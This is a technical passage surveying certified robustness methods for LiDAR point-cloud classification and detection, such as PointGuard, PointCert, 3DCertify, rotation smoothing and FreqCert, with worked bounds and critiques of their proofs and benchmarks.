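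If the set is too small, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the attack. After 2020, studies commonly assumed that a spoofer could inject 200 points, and a certificate for 200 added points would have matched that assumption. Three years later, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points into the same model of sensor, an attack that certificate would not have covered.

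## Certifying a point cloud against added, deleted and altered points

PointGuard and PointCert certify a classifier against an attacker who can add, delete or modify up to a set number of points. Both methods use the base model to label small samples of the point cloud and then take a majority vote, but they form the samples differently. Both assume that the cloud contains a single object and return one label for it.

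### Why Gaussian smoothing fails when the number of points changes

The proof for Gaussian smoothing compares noisy copies of the original input with those of the altered input. The two collections overlap, so the votes on the original's copies limit how much the votes on the altered input's copies can differ.

Adding a single point removes the overlap between the noisy copies of the original cloud and those of the altered one. A cloud of 1,000 points has 3,000 coordinates, as does every noisy copy of it. With one more point, the altered cloud and all its noisy copies have 3,003, so no noisy copy of one cloud can equal a noisy copy of the other. The base model could label every 1,000-point copy "car" and every 1,001-point copy "cyclist", and nobody could tell from the votes on the original cloud.

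If a scan were stored with one slot per laser pulse, the list would have a fixed length. Adding a point would then change a slot from "no return" to a distance, and Gaussian noise never turns one into the other.

Smoothing can still certify robustness against modified points, since moving a point leaves the count unchanged, but the certified radius has to be converted into a number of points. In ModelNet40, the usual benchmark of 3D shapes, two points are at most 2√3 (about 3.46) apart. Moving r points by that distance gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.46 · √r, so certifying against one modified point takes a radius of 3.46, and against 30 about 19. At σ = 0.5, even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 1.9, which is too small to certify against one modified point.

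### PointGuard: voting over random subsets

Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, replaced the noise with random sampling. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a subset size k. Most of the experiments used 16.
2. Draw k different points at random from the cloud and let the base model label them. Repeat this 10,000 times.
3. Predict the label with the most votes.
4. Compute from the counts a lower bound p on the winner's true share of the votes and an upper bound q on the runner-up's. The bounds may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.0001.
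5. If p exceeds q, find the largest number of altered points r for which the winner is certain to stay ahead. Otherwise abstain.

Every subset has k points no matter how many points the attacker adds or deletes, so the original and altered clouds can produce identical subsets, which restores the overlap the proof requires.

Suppose an attacker modifies 30 points in a cloud of 2,048, and each random subset contains k = 16 points. About 79% of subsets contain none of the modified points, so the base model gives them the same labels as before the attack. The other 21% contain at least one modified point and could receive any label. In the worst case, the subsets they replace were all labeled as the winning class, and the new ones are all labeled as the runner-up. The winner then loses 21 percentage points and the runner-up gains 21, so the certificate requires an original lead of more than 42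 percentage points.

Adding points does less damage than altering them. All the original subsets remain possible, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Deleting points does the least damage, because every subset of the reduced cloud was already a subset of the original. In the table, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n.

| Attack on r points | The lead p − q must exceed | With r = 30, n = 2,048, k = 16 |
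|---|---|---|
| Modification | 2 − 2 · C(n−r, k) / C(n, k) | 42 points |
| Addition | C(n+r, k) / C(n, k) − 1 | 26 points |
| Deletion | 1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k) | 21 points |

An attacker may also combine the three operations. Replacing one point with another counts as one modification, and no mixture of r operations is worse than r modifications. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so certifying against more changes would require information about the base model beyond its votes.

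The first row implies a limit that applies to every base model. A lead cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so r modified points are certifiable only if a random subset is more likely than not to miss all of them, which means C(n−r, k) / C(n, k) must be more than one half. With 2,048 points and k = 16, the limit is 86 modified points.

On ModelNet40, PointGuard with k = 16 reached a certified accuracy of 69.7% at 30 modified points, while the undefended classifier fell to an empirical accuracy of 0%. Gaussian smoothing also scored 0%, because Liu and colleagues ran it at σ = 0.5, where no cloud can get a certificate for even one modified point. The comparison shows that an L2 ball is a poor match for this attack, and a far better base model would not have changed the result.

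PointGuard certified 73.4% of test clouds against the deletion of 50 points, 64.3% against 100 and 53.5% against 150. For comparison, Liu and colleagues cite DUP-Net, a defence that discards outlying points but has no proof of robustness. Its empirical accuracy under one deletion attack was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% respectively. PointGuard's certified figures are only three to four percentage points lower, though they come from a different model.

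A smaller k makes each subset less likely to include altered points, but it also leaves less of the object's shape visible, so accuracy without an attack falls. The base model also has to train on subsets, because a model trained only on complete clouds is bad at recognising an object from 16 scattered points, and the certificates shrink as a result.

### PointCert: one group for every point

PointGuard's certificate has a small probability of being wrong. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second produces 36,000 scans an hour. With one object to classify in each, an error probability of 0.0001 allows three or four wrong certificates an hour. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, removed the randomness altogether:

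1. Choose a number of groups m. The main experiments used 400.
2. Write each point's coordinates as a string of text and pass it through a hash function, which turns any text into a large, random-looking number. Divide this number by m and use the remainder as the number of the point's group.
3. Let the base model label each group, skipping empty ones.
4. Predict the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, choose the one that comes first in a fixed list.

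A point's group depends only on its own coordinates, so adding or deleting a point affects only one group. Modifying a point can affect two, because its new coordinates usually put it in a different group. Zhang and colleagues define the impact factor τ as the maximum number of groups that one added, deleted or modified point can affect. It is 1 for additions or deletions and 2 for modifications or any mixture.

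At worst, every affected group switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certified perturbation size is therefore

t = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − tie term) / (2τ)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The tie term is 1 if the runner-up comes before the winner in the fixed list, since it would then win a tie, and 0 otherwise. (If several rivals are close, the one with the highest total of votes plus tie term counts as the runner-up.)

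Suppose 320 of 400 groups vote "car", 40 vote "van" and the rest vote for other labels, so "car" leads by 280. If "car" comes before "van" in the label list, it wins ties, and PointCert certifies 280/2 = 140 additions or deletions, or 280/4 = 70 modifications. If 140 additions each switch a vote from "car" to "van", the two labels tie at 180 votes each and "car" still wins. If "van" came first in the list, the certified sizes would be 139 and 69.

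The guarantee has no error probability and doesn't depend on keeping the hash function secret. An attacker who knows the function can aim each false point at a different group, but the formula accounts for this. PointGuard would also be deterministic if it reused the same random numbers every time. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, its certified accuracy was low, because one added point can then change every subset.

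On ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, PointCert certified 79% of test clouds at 50 perturbed points, in any mixture of additions, deletions and modifications. It divided each cloud into 400 groups, averaging 25 points each, and took up to half a second to classify one cloud. With 400 groups, the method cannot certify more than 200 additions or 100 modifications, because even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 400. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves fewer points in each, so the base model makes more mistakes.

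Certified accuracy also depends on how evenly the points are divided among the groups. When Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler hash based on the average of a point's coordinates, group sizes varied more and certified accuracy fell.

The paper also compared three ways of preparing the base model. Training it on groups gave the best certificates and produced the 79%. Using a model trained only on complete clouds gave the worst. The third option adds a completion network in front of such a model to reconstruct a whole object from a few points. This improved the certificates, though less than training on groups did. It suits a company that can query somebody else's classifier but can't retrain it.

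### Why PointGuard scored 0% in the PointCert tests

In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues report 0% certified accuracy for PointGuard at 50 perturbed points. They set its k to 256 so that both methods would be about equally accurate without an attack. With 10,000 points and k = 256, however, PointGuard can certify robustness to at most 26 modified points, because at 27 most random subsets contain a modified point. Its certified accuracy at 50 modified points would therefore have been 0% with any base model.

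To certify 50 modifications in such a cloud, k can be no larger than 137. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tried several values of k and found that PointGuard with a very small k withstood more perturbed points but, without an attack, was much less accurate than PointCert. They attribute the lower accuracy to the statistical margin that PointGuard subtracts because it estimates its vote shares from a sample. With 10,000 subsets, that margin reduces the lead by at most about five percentage points, so it should matter only when the vote is close. Liu and colleagues had found that PointGuard with k = 16 was only slightly less accurate than an undefended classifier.

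The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable either, because 30 points are 1.5% of a 2,048-point cloud and 50 points are 0.5% of a 10,000-point cloud. Zhang and colleagues also trained their base models on only half of the training data, because they reserved the other half for the completion network. They report that PointCert still outperforms the other methods when all of them receive smaller clouds. The two research groups overlap, and nobody outside them seems to have repeated the comparison.

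For samples of equal size, PointGuard has the higher theoretical limit because an added point only creates new subsets and leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas in PointCert it joins an existing group and may corrupt that group's vote. PointCert's advantage in the experiments comes from the base model, which apparently reached the same accuracy with far fewer points per vote.

### What is left for a distant car

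A car 60 metres away returns about 60 points to the Waymo roof sensor, which PointCert can divide into at most 60 non-empty groups. Even if the classifier labels all 60 groups "car", the certificate covers only 30 added points or 15 modified ones. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported that a spoofer could reliably place up to 60 points, and later attacks injected thousands.

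A unanimous vote is also implausible. With m = 400, the 60 points would fall into about 56 groups, and about 52 of these would hold a single point. A single point has a position but no shape, so the base model can't use it to tell a car from a pedestrian. The examples in the PointCert paper reconstruct objects from up to 32 points, but no network can infer a shape from one, so the completion network doesn't solve this problem.

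Larger groups give the base model more points for each prediction but leave fewer votes. The table shows the most that each method could certify if every sample had 25 points (the average in the PointCert experiments), the base model never made a mistake, and there were no tie term.

| Point cloud | Points | PointGuard: additions | PointGuard: modifications | PointCert: additions | PointCert: modifications |
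|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 object | 10,000 | about 280 | about 270 | 200 | 100 |
| Car at 10 m | 2,000 | 55 | 54 | 40 | 20 |
| Car at 30 m | 230 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Car at 60 m | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the car at 60 metres, these limits are well below the general limit for all methods, which requires the certified sizes with and without the car to add up to less than 60. They are lower because each vote needs 25 points.

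The calculation assumes that other software has already cut the car out of the scan. Sampling from the whole scan instead wouldn't help, because a random subset would need to contain about 42% of the scan to include about 25 of the car's 60 points. At least one of two modified points would then appear in about two thirds of all subsets, so the certificate would again cover only one modified point.

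The certificates are larger for deletions. With 25-point subsets and 10,000 unanimous votes, PointGuard could certify 9 deletions for the car at 60 metres and about 420 for the car at 10 metres, roughly 15% and 21% of their points. But the removal attacks in ATLAS, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues at Georgia Tech, deleted between 90% and 100% of the points in a sector. Losing a fifth of its points seldom hides a nearby car, so the certificate covers the cases where a removal attack is least likely to work.

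In the PointCert experiments, PointGuard kept higher empirical accuracy than PointCert when an attacker deleted thousands of points from a benchmark cloud. PointGuard's subsets still had k points each, while PointCert's groups became steadily smaller.

These numbers are for the worst attacker the budget allows, but a real spoofer can't aim at particular PointCert groups, because the hash depends on a point's exact coordinates and injected points land up to about ten centimetres from their target. So 140 false points would fall into groups at random and reach about 118 of the 400. Many groups with 25 genuine points and one false one would probably keep their vote. This randomness helps only against small attacks, since a thousand false points would reach about 367 groups, most of them more than once.

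### ModelNet40, ScanObjectNN and road scans

The published results for both methods come from benchmarks of isolated objects. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed 3D models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers turn each model into a point cloud by sampling its surface, so they can choose the number of points. Liu and colleagues used 2,048 points, and Zhang and colleagues used 10,000. *Noise-resistant Deep Learning for Object Classification in 3D Point Clouds* (2018) describes such computer-designed models as cleaned by hand, with practically no noise or occlusion.

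Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, built ScanObjectNN because they thought datasets like ModelNet40 had become too easy, with classifiers reaching about 92% accuracy on it. ScanObjectNN contains 2,902 objects in 15 categories, taken from scans of real rooms. Many objects are incomplete because something blocked the scanner's view, and pieces of the background remain attached. Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on versions with and without the background, at nearly 10,000 points per object. Liu and colleagues used ScanNet, another indoor dataset, whose points also include colour.

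ScanObjectNN is closer to a road scan than ModelNet40, but the remaining differences all make certification harder on the road. An indoor object in the dataset has thousands of points, while a distant car has a few dozen. A vehicle's LiDAR records only the side of an object that faces it. The points lie in rows, one per beam, so a distant pedestrian may appear as a few short lines. *ModelNet40-E* (2025) lists noise, occlusion, sparse points and misalignment as common problems in real scans.

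*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares driving datasets and supports the concern about sparse data. On the nuScenes dataset, recorded with a 32-beam sensor, detectors were fragile when an attack deleted points. The study attributes this to the loss of essential landmarks in scans that were already sparse. But the denser 64-beam Waymo scans gave no protection against attacks that shift points, so more beams don't make a detector robust in general.

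The benchmarks also leave out one of the two main spoofing attacks, which makes a phantom car appear where there is no object. Every test cloud contains an object that the classifier has to name. A certificate against phantom cars would have to prove that the answer "nothing here" stays the same, and neither set of categories includes that answer.

### Work since 2023

PointCert still appears to be the most recent certificate for points added to or deleted from a single cloud. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (July 2026) named only PointGuard as an example of certified robustness in 3D classification. Subset voting is also used for other inputs, and *MMCert* (2024) extends it to models that combine two sensors.

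Much of the other recent work improves empirical accuracy without proving robustness. *Beyond Defenses* (2026), for example, trains classifiers to rely more on the intrinsic shape of an object's surface. In tests on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, this raised average accuracy across a range of attacks by 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 9 on the other.

The newest certificate for point clouds, from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025), covers small shifts of the existing points but not additions or deletions. Certificates that limit the number of modified points handle such shifts badly. If a sensor moves by one millimetre, every point in the scan has new coordinates, which counts as 10,000 modifications in a cloud of 10,000 points. PointCert would also assign nearly all the points to new groups. The predicted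 label would probably stay the same, but neither PointGuard nor PointCert could prove it.

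## Certifying a point cloud against shifted points, rotation and deformation

A certificate for shifted points has to bound how far the points move rather than how many change. An L2 ball describes independent movements well, such as those from measurement noise, but describes rotation poorly because it moves all the points together.

### Why a small rotation is a large L2 change

Researchers usually centre each benchmark object and scale it to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. Rotating the object by an angle θ moves a point at distance d from the axis by 2d · sin(θ/2). For N points with a root-mean-square distance d from the axis, the L2 norm of the change to the whole point cloud is 2d · sin(θ/2) · √N. The table assumes d is 0.5.

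| Rotation | L2 norm, 64 points | L2 norm, 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 3° | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 10° | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 60° | 4 | 16 |

Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes gives a certified radius of 1.9, which corresponds to a rotation of about 7° for a cloud of 1,024 points. Even this small rotation requires a base model that recognises objects through very heavy noise, because at this σ the noise typically moves a point by 0.87 times the object's radius.

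An L2 radius of 16 lets an attacker move each of 1,024 points by half the object's radius in any direction, which is probably enough to reshape a chair into a table. If so, a classifier that tells chairs from tables can't have a certificate that large for both, even with a better proof. A rotation about a known axis varies only in its angle, so a certificate over a range of angles doesn't have to cover reshaped chairs.

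### 3DCertify: bounding the network over a range of angles

Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) introduced 3DCertify in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* and describe it as the first verifier for point cloud networks. It uses bound propagation, so its guarantee is deterministic. The network it verifies is a version of PointNet, which passes every point through the same few layers, keeps the largest value of each of 1,024 features across all points, and classifies the object from these maxima.

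The first stage computes where each point can go. In the paper's example, the point (1, 1, 1) rotates by up to 90° either way about the vertical axis, and its x-coordinate becomes cos θ − sin θ. 3DCertify replaces this curve with the straight line 1 − θ (with θ in radians) plus an error term, and interval arithmetic places the error between −2.47 and 1.23. The true error stays between −1.57 and 0, so the bound is valid but loose. For rotations of up to 1° either way, the error bound shrinks to less than 0.0002.

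Lorenz and colleagues therefore split a wide range of angles into 2° pieces and certify each piece separately. A range of ±60° about one axis takes 60 pieces. With three axes, the counts for each axis multiply, so ±5° about each axis takes 125 pieces and ±60° would take 216,000.

The second stage carries these bounds through the network. They can become loose at max pooling, which keeps the largest value across all points. Earlier verifiers used a constant as the upper bound on the maximum, which ignores how the maximum depends on the angle. Suppose one input lies between −1 and 0.25, and another, x, lies between 0 and 1. The constant bound is 1 for every x, while 3DCertify's bound is 0.25 + 0.75x, which drops to 0.25 when x is 0. Computing such a bound for thousands of inputs at once would take too long, so 3DCertify pools groups of at most ten values and then pools the results.

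In tests on 100 ModelNet40 objects with 64 points each, Lorenz and colleagues certified 95.7% of the correctly classified objects against rotations of ±60° about the vertical axis. The share was 73.9% for ±10° about two axes and 58.7% for ±5° about all three. They note that the network itself may limit these results, since an earlier attack on another model succeeded 95% of the time with rotations of at most 2.81° about three axes.

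Larger clouds were harder to certify because more values enter the pooling step. For rotations of up to ±3° about the vertical axis, without splitting the range, the certified share fell from 97.5% at 16 points to 37.1% at 1,024, compared with 28.1% at 1,024 under the old pooling bound. Lorenz and colleagues had to leave out PointNet's T-Nets, subnetworks that improve its accuracy, because verifiers of this type can't bound them efficiently.

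### Smoothing over the angle

Randomized smoothing can certify a point cloud against rotation without analysing the pooling step. It makes many copies of the cloud, rotates each by a random angle instead of adding noise to the coordinates, and takes a vote among the base model's labels. Rotations about a single axis add up, so an attacker's rotation only shifts the centre of the random angles. The proof for images therefore applies to the angle alone. The certified radius is the angle σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level and p is the winning label's share of the vote, and it doesn't depend directly on the number of points. With σ = 60° and p = 99.9%, the radius is about 185°, which covers every rotation about that axis.

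Two groups published versions of this idea in 2022. In *3DeformRS*, Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022) tested four networks on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN with 1,024 points per object. They covered rotation, shifts of the whole object, shearing, twisting, tapering, general linear changes and independent noise on every point. Each certificate used 1,000 random samples and allowed an error probability of 0.001.

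On ModelNet40, the average certified angle about the vertical axis ranged from 44° for CurveNet, the most accurate network on unaltered objects, to 151° for PointNet, the least accurate. PointNet's training had included random rotations about this axis. On ScanObjectNN, where it had no such training, its average fell to 17°. The benefit was also specific to that axis. When Pérez and colleagues added rotations about a second axis, PointNet came last on ModelNet40 too. Training two other networks on deformed objects improved their certificates and changed their accuracy on unaltered objects by less than 1.5 percentage points.

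These averages are somewhat optimistic because Pérez and colleagues certified each object at several noise levels and kept the largest radius. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, and a vehicle would have to use one chosen before seeing the object. If the software chose a level for each scan, an attacker's change could alter the choice, which the theorem doesn't cover. The error probabilities also add up across levels. With 18 levels, the most they used in their comparison with 3DCertify, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could reach 1.8%.

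*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) extends the method to transformations whose parameters don't simply add when one follows another. For example, rotating an object by 10° about one axis and then by 10° about another isn't a 20° rotation about an axis in between. For rotations about an arbitrary axis, *TPC* applies a grid of sample rotations to the object and certifies a small L2 ball around each result, using ordinary smoothing with noise on the coordinates. If each ball reaches far enough towards its neighbours, together they cover every rotation in the range.

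The grid has to be fine, because each ball covers only a small range of rotations. A 64-point object in a sphere of radius 1 has an L2 norm of at most 8, so a ball of radius 0.1 is guaranteed to cover only 0.0125 radians, or 0.7°, in each direction. For rotations about one axis, samples could be 1.4° apart. An arbitrary rotation has three parameters, so halving the spacing takes about eight times as many samples.

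The table compares the two approaches on PointNet with 64 points. Chu and colleagues recalculated the 3DCertify figures shown here as shares of all test objects, including misclassified ones.

| Certified accuracy, ModelNet40 | 3DCertify (deterministic) | TPC (99.9% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis, ±20° | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Vertical axis, ±60° | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Vertical axis, any angle | – | 81.3% |
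| Three axes, ±2° each | 61.6% | 81.4% |
| Three axes, ±5° each | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| Any axis, up to 15° | – | 55.5% |
| Twist about the vertical axis, ±20° | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| Taper along the vertical axis, up to 0.2 | 23.9% | 76.5% |

Chu and colleagues use the twist result, 83.8% against 20.3%, as their main example of progress. Much of the gap probably arises because Lorenz and colleagues seem not to have split the range into pieces in the run that gave 20.3%. In the same set of results, they certify only 8.7% of correctly classified objects against three-axis rotations of ±1.5°, but with 2° pieces they certify about 70% at ±2°. A twist has a single parameter, so splitting its range would have taken little extra computation. Chu and colleagues also trained their base models separately for each transformation, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the certificate.

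The comparison at 1,024 points has a similar weakness. For rotations of ±3°, Pérez and colleagues report that smoothing certifies 100% of the correctly classified objects, while 3DCertify, again run without splitting the rotation range into pieces, certifies 37.1%. Their appendix reports 99% for 3DCertify with 64 points and 2° pieces.

Smoothing probably still has an advantage on large clouds. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, certified accuracy for rotation by any angle about the vertical axis rose from 73.6% with 16 points to 83.8% with 1,024, because the base model recognises a denser cloud more reliably. Smoothing was also faster in the tests by Pérez and colleagues, taking about 40 seconds per noise level at any angle, while 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds on an ordinary processor for a range of 1° and 89,000 for 10°. However, 3DCertify certifies the network itself, which then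 labels each object in a single pass, whereas smoothing needs many.

In driving, these certificates suit an error in the sensor's recorded direction, which leaves the measured points unchanged but makes the software rotate them all by the wrong angle. If other software has already cut out and centred an object, a half-degree error rotates its points by half a degree, well inside every range in the table.

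When a car turns at a junction, the new LiDAR scan isn't a rotated copy of the old one. The sensor records only the side of the car that faces it, so the turn hides some surfaces and exposes others. ModelNet40 doesn't show this effect, since its clouds contain points from all sides of each object.

### Using what the model is known to ignore

Some models are designed to give a point cloud and a shifted copy of it the same label, for example by first subtracting the average position of the points. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, use such an invariance to enlarge an existing certificate. They first prove that Gaussian smoothing preserves this invariance. If shifting or rotating the whole cloud, or reordering its points, doesn't change the base model's label, it doesn't change the smoothed model's label either.

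Suppose smoothing certifies every cloud within L2 distance r of the original. Because the model gives a cloud and any shifted copy of it the same label, the certificate also covers every cloud that a shift would bring within that distance. To check this, the method subtracts the average displacement from each point's displacement and compares the L2 norm of the remainder with r. For example, moving all 1,024 points by 0.01 in the same direction is a change of 0.32 in the L2 norm, which is outside a certified radius of 0.1. Subtracting the average displacement leaves zero, so the certificate covers the shift.

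For a model whose output doesn't change when the cloud is rotated, the method uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the rotation that best aligns the altered cloud with the original, then measures the remaining difference. A cloud turned by 60° with a little noise on each point is therefore treated as if it had only the noise. None of the methods above certifies this combination, because they allow either an exact rotation or a limited movement of every point.

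Schuchardt and Günnemann also derive the largest certificate possible given the vote shares and the invariance. It can be much larger than the simple version, but the two are close when the smoothing noise is small.

The model's output must be exactly the same before and after the transformation. Training PointNet on randomly rotated objects makes the same label likely but doesn't guarantee it, so PointNet doesn't meet this requirement. Models that meet it for every rotation lose information that matters on a road, because they give the same output for an upright object and one that has fallen over.

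### FreqCert: groups based on frequency

The paper by Zhou and colleagues, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, returns to independent shifts of the points and certifies them by voting. Unlike PointCert's hash, the grouping in FreqCert, the new method, depends on a property that should change only gradually as the points move:

1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, giving closer pairs a stronger link. The result is a graph, a network of connected points.
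2. Compute the graph Fourier transform. Ordinary Fourier analysis splits a sound into slow and fast vibrations. The graph version produces patterns of values over the points. In low-frequency patterns, linked points have similar values, and in high-frequency patterns, the values change sharply from point to point. Keep the 128 lowest frequencies.
3. Find each point's dominant frequency, which is the pattern with the largest squared value at that point.
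4. Divide the 128 frequencies into 32 bands. For each band, draw 128 points at random, favouring those whose dominant frequency lies near the middle of the band. The groups overlap, so one point can belong to several.
5. Let the base model label each group, and predict the label with the most votes.

On ModelNet40 with 1,024 points per object, the paper reports certified accuracy above zero for total L2 changes up to about 0.12, with a steep drop near 0.10. Smaller groups of 32 points extended the range to about 0.14 but lowered the accuracy for small changes. On ScanObjectNN, certified accuracy fell faster as the permitted change grew.

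Chu and colleagues published L2 certificates for point clouds in 2022. With ordinary coordinate noise, they reached 77.3% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1, using 256 points per object. FreqCert came later, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as, to their knowledge, the first certification framework for continuous L2 changes to point clouds.

### What the FreqCert proof leaves open

The proof's first step is that small shifts don't change which points belong to which group, and its second is that the groups therefore keep their labels. But the points inside each group have still moved, so the base model receives a different input, and the theorem includes no condition on how the model's output changes in response.

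For example, suppose an object has a flat front at x = 0.5, and the base model answers "lorry" if no point lies beyond x = 0.5 and "bus" otherwise. If the whole cloud moves forward by a millionth of a unit, all distances between points stay the same, and so do the graph, the frequencies and the groups (assuming the same random draws). But the model's answer changes from "lorry" to "bus" for every group that contains a point from the front. A real network is unlikely to be this sensitive, but a certificate has to rule the possibility out. PointCert doesn't have this problem, because a group that the attacker hasn't touched contains the same points as before.

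The certified radius also does not depend on the vote margin. The theorem allows up to 15 of the 32 groups to change their labels. The result stays the same if all 32 agreed at the start, but if 17 groups voted "car" and 15 voted "van", two groups switching to "van" would reverse it.

Several steps in the argument about group membership also fail. The proof keeps the frequency patterns fixed while the points move, but the method computes those patterns from the distances between points. The proof also relies on 2x + x² being less than x/2 for small positive x, which is never true because 2x is greater than x/2.

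Another error makes the radius too large. The proof limits each point's movement with an expression that divides by √K, where K is the number of frequencies, but a later line multiplies by √K. With K = 128, correcting this makes the radius 64 times smaller. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the radius of 0.12 becomes about 0.002.

The 0.12 is therefore not a proven bound, but the empirical results don't depend on the proof. Under a standard gradient-based attack with a total L2 change of 1.25, FreqCert was 74.8% accurate, compared with 70.6% and 68.6% for two defences without certificates. However, the paper's description of the attack doesn't mention the grouping step, so an attack designed to account for that step might succeed more often.

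A repair would need a separate guarantee for the base model, such as a Lipschitz constant that limits how much its scores change when the points in a group move. The method would then certify a group only if its membership and label were stable, and would subtract the votes of the uncertified groups from the actual lead.

### Why the smoothing baseline scored almost nothing

Zhou and colleagues compare FreqCert with Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.5, which certified no test object beyond a radius of 0.02. At that noise level, the smoothing formula gives a radius of about 1.2 (0.5 × 2.33) for a vote share of 99%. A radius of 0.02 corresponds to a vote share of only 51.6%, so the base model hardly ever gave the correct label a clear majority.

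The likely reason is the noise level. At σ = 0.5, a typical point moves by 0.87 of the object's radius, or about 2.1 metres on a car with a half-length of 2.4 metres, though Zhou and colleagues describe the noise as weak. They don't state whether they trained the base model on noisy clouds, and a model trained only on clean ones would have little chance of recognising objects after this much noise.

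Other experiments suggest that smoothing works much better with less noise. At σ = 0.05, a vote share of 0.99 gives a radius of about 0.12, the same as FreqCert's reported limit. Pérez and colleagues chose the best noise level for each object and obtained average certified radii of 0.07 to 0.10 on ModelNet40, with 1,024 points and networks that hadn't trained on this kind of noise. Choosing the level this way raises the averages, but it can't explain the difference from a method that certifies almost nothing.

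### From an L2 radius to millimetres

Dividing an L2 radius r on a scaled object by √N gives the root-mean-square shift per point when all N points move, and multiplying by the object's real radius converts that shift to metres. For FreqCert, with a radius of 0.12 and 1,024 points, the scaled shift is 0.12/√1,024 = 0.00375. If the real radius is taken as half the length of a 4.8-metre car, or 2.4 metres, each point may move by about 9 millimetres.

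This conversion assumes that the object fits in a sphere of radius 1. Zhou and colleagues don't describe the scaling in their experiments, but their proof assumes that no point lies more than 1 unit from the origin. They define robustness in one place by how far each point moves, but their theorems and experiments use the total movement of all the points. If 0.12 were a limit for each point, all the points on the car could move by 29 centimetres at once.

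The table applies the same conversion to the other methods. For the L2 certificates, it assumes that the change is spread evenly over the points.

| Method | Points | Certified change | Shift per point on the car | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate smoothing in TPC | 64 | L2 norm of 0.1 | 30 mm | 70.8% |
| Coordinate smoothing in TPC | 256 | L2 norm of 0.1 | 15 mm | 77.3% |
| FreqCert | 1,024 | L2 norm of 0.12 | 9 mm | close to zero; proof incomplete |
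| 3DCertify with provable training | 2,048 | 0.01 in every coordinate | 24 mm along each axis | about 73% |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Lorenz and colleagues limited the change in each coordinate instead of the total change. They trained PointNet on the verifier's interval bounds to make it easy to certify. With 2,048 points, the network classified 77.4% of objects correctly, and 3DCertify certified 94.9% of those. In the corresponding tests with 64 and 256 points, 3DCertify certified no objects after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it certified 22.2% of correctly classified objects with 64 points and 3.2% with 256. Training on the bounds also lowered clean accuracy, from 85.7% to 77.6% with 64 points.

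For ordinary measurement noise, this older deterministic certificate is more useful than the L2 certificates in the table. It holds when all 2,048 points move by up to 24 millimetres along each axis at once, a total L2 change of up to 0.78. But it no longer applies if any point moves more than 24 millimetres along any axis. An L2 radius of 0.12 would allow a single point to move by 29 centimetres if the others stayed still.

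Whether FreqCert's reported radius of 9 millimetres would be enough depends on the sensor. Ordinary noise that scatters the points by 5 millimetres uses about half the radius, while a scatter of 20 millimetres is more than twice the radius even without an attack. A LiDAR would have to time its pulses to within about 60 picoseconds to keep the distance error below 9 millimetres. By the formula at the start of this section, a rotation of about 0.4° also uses up the whole radius, so the half-degree calibration error would exceed it.

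The number of points also limits FreqCert on the road. Each group needs 128 different points, but the Waymo roof sensor records only about 60 on a car 60 metres away. At 30 metres it records about 230, so every group would contain more than half of them, and a single moved point could affect most of the 32 votes.

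## Certifying detection and segmentation instead of a single label

A detector returns a list of boxes instead of one label, so an attack can remove a pedestrian's box, add a box for a car that isn't there, or move a box into the next lane without changing the number of boxes. Each of these errors needs its own proof, because ruling out one doesn't rule out the others. For example, a detector that reported a car at every possible position would never miss a car, but it would report many that aren't there.

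Recall is the share of real objects a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object. Certified recall is the share of real objects the detector provably still finds under every change in the perturbation set. Researchers disagree about what counts as finding an object. Some require a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while others accept any box that touches the object, or count an alarm as a detection.

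### Median smoothing: percentiles instead of votes

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method, median smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a camera image and runs a ready-made detector on each. It then takes the median of the box positions instead of a vote, because exact positions rarely agree between copies.

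An average would also give a single answer, but its provable bound depends on the whole range of possible values. The experiments used noise of σ = 0.25 and perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.36. With these settings and an image 1,000 pixels wide, the proof guarantees only that an average left edge at pixel 500 stays between pixels 75 and 925, even if all the noisy copies agree.

The bound on a median depends on how closely the copies agree. If a share p of the copies lies below a given value, a perturbation of length ε can reduce that share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), by the same argument as for classifiers. Here ε/σ is 1.44, so a value above 92.5% of the copies before the attack is still above at least half of them afterwards, and the median cannot rise past it. For the same reason, the median cannot fall below the 7.5th percentile. If the middle 85% of copies put the left edge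 between pixels 410 and 416, the median stays in that range under every perturbation in the set.

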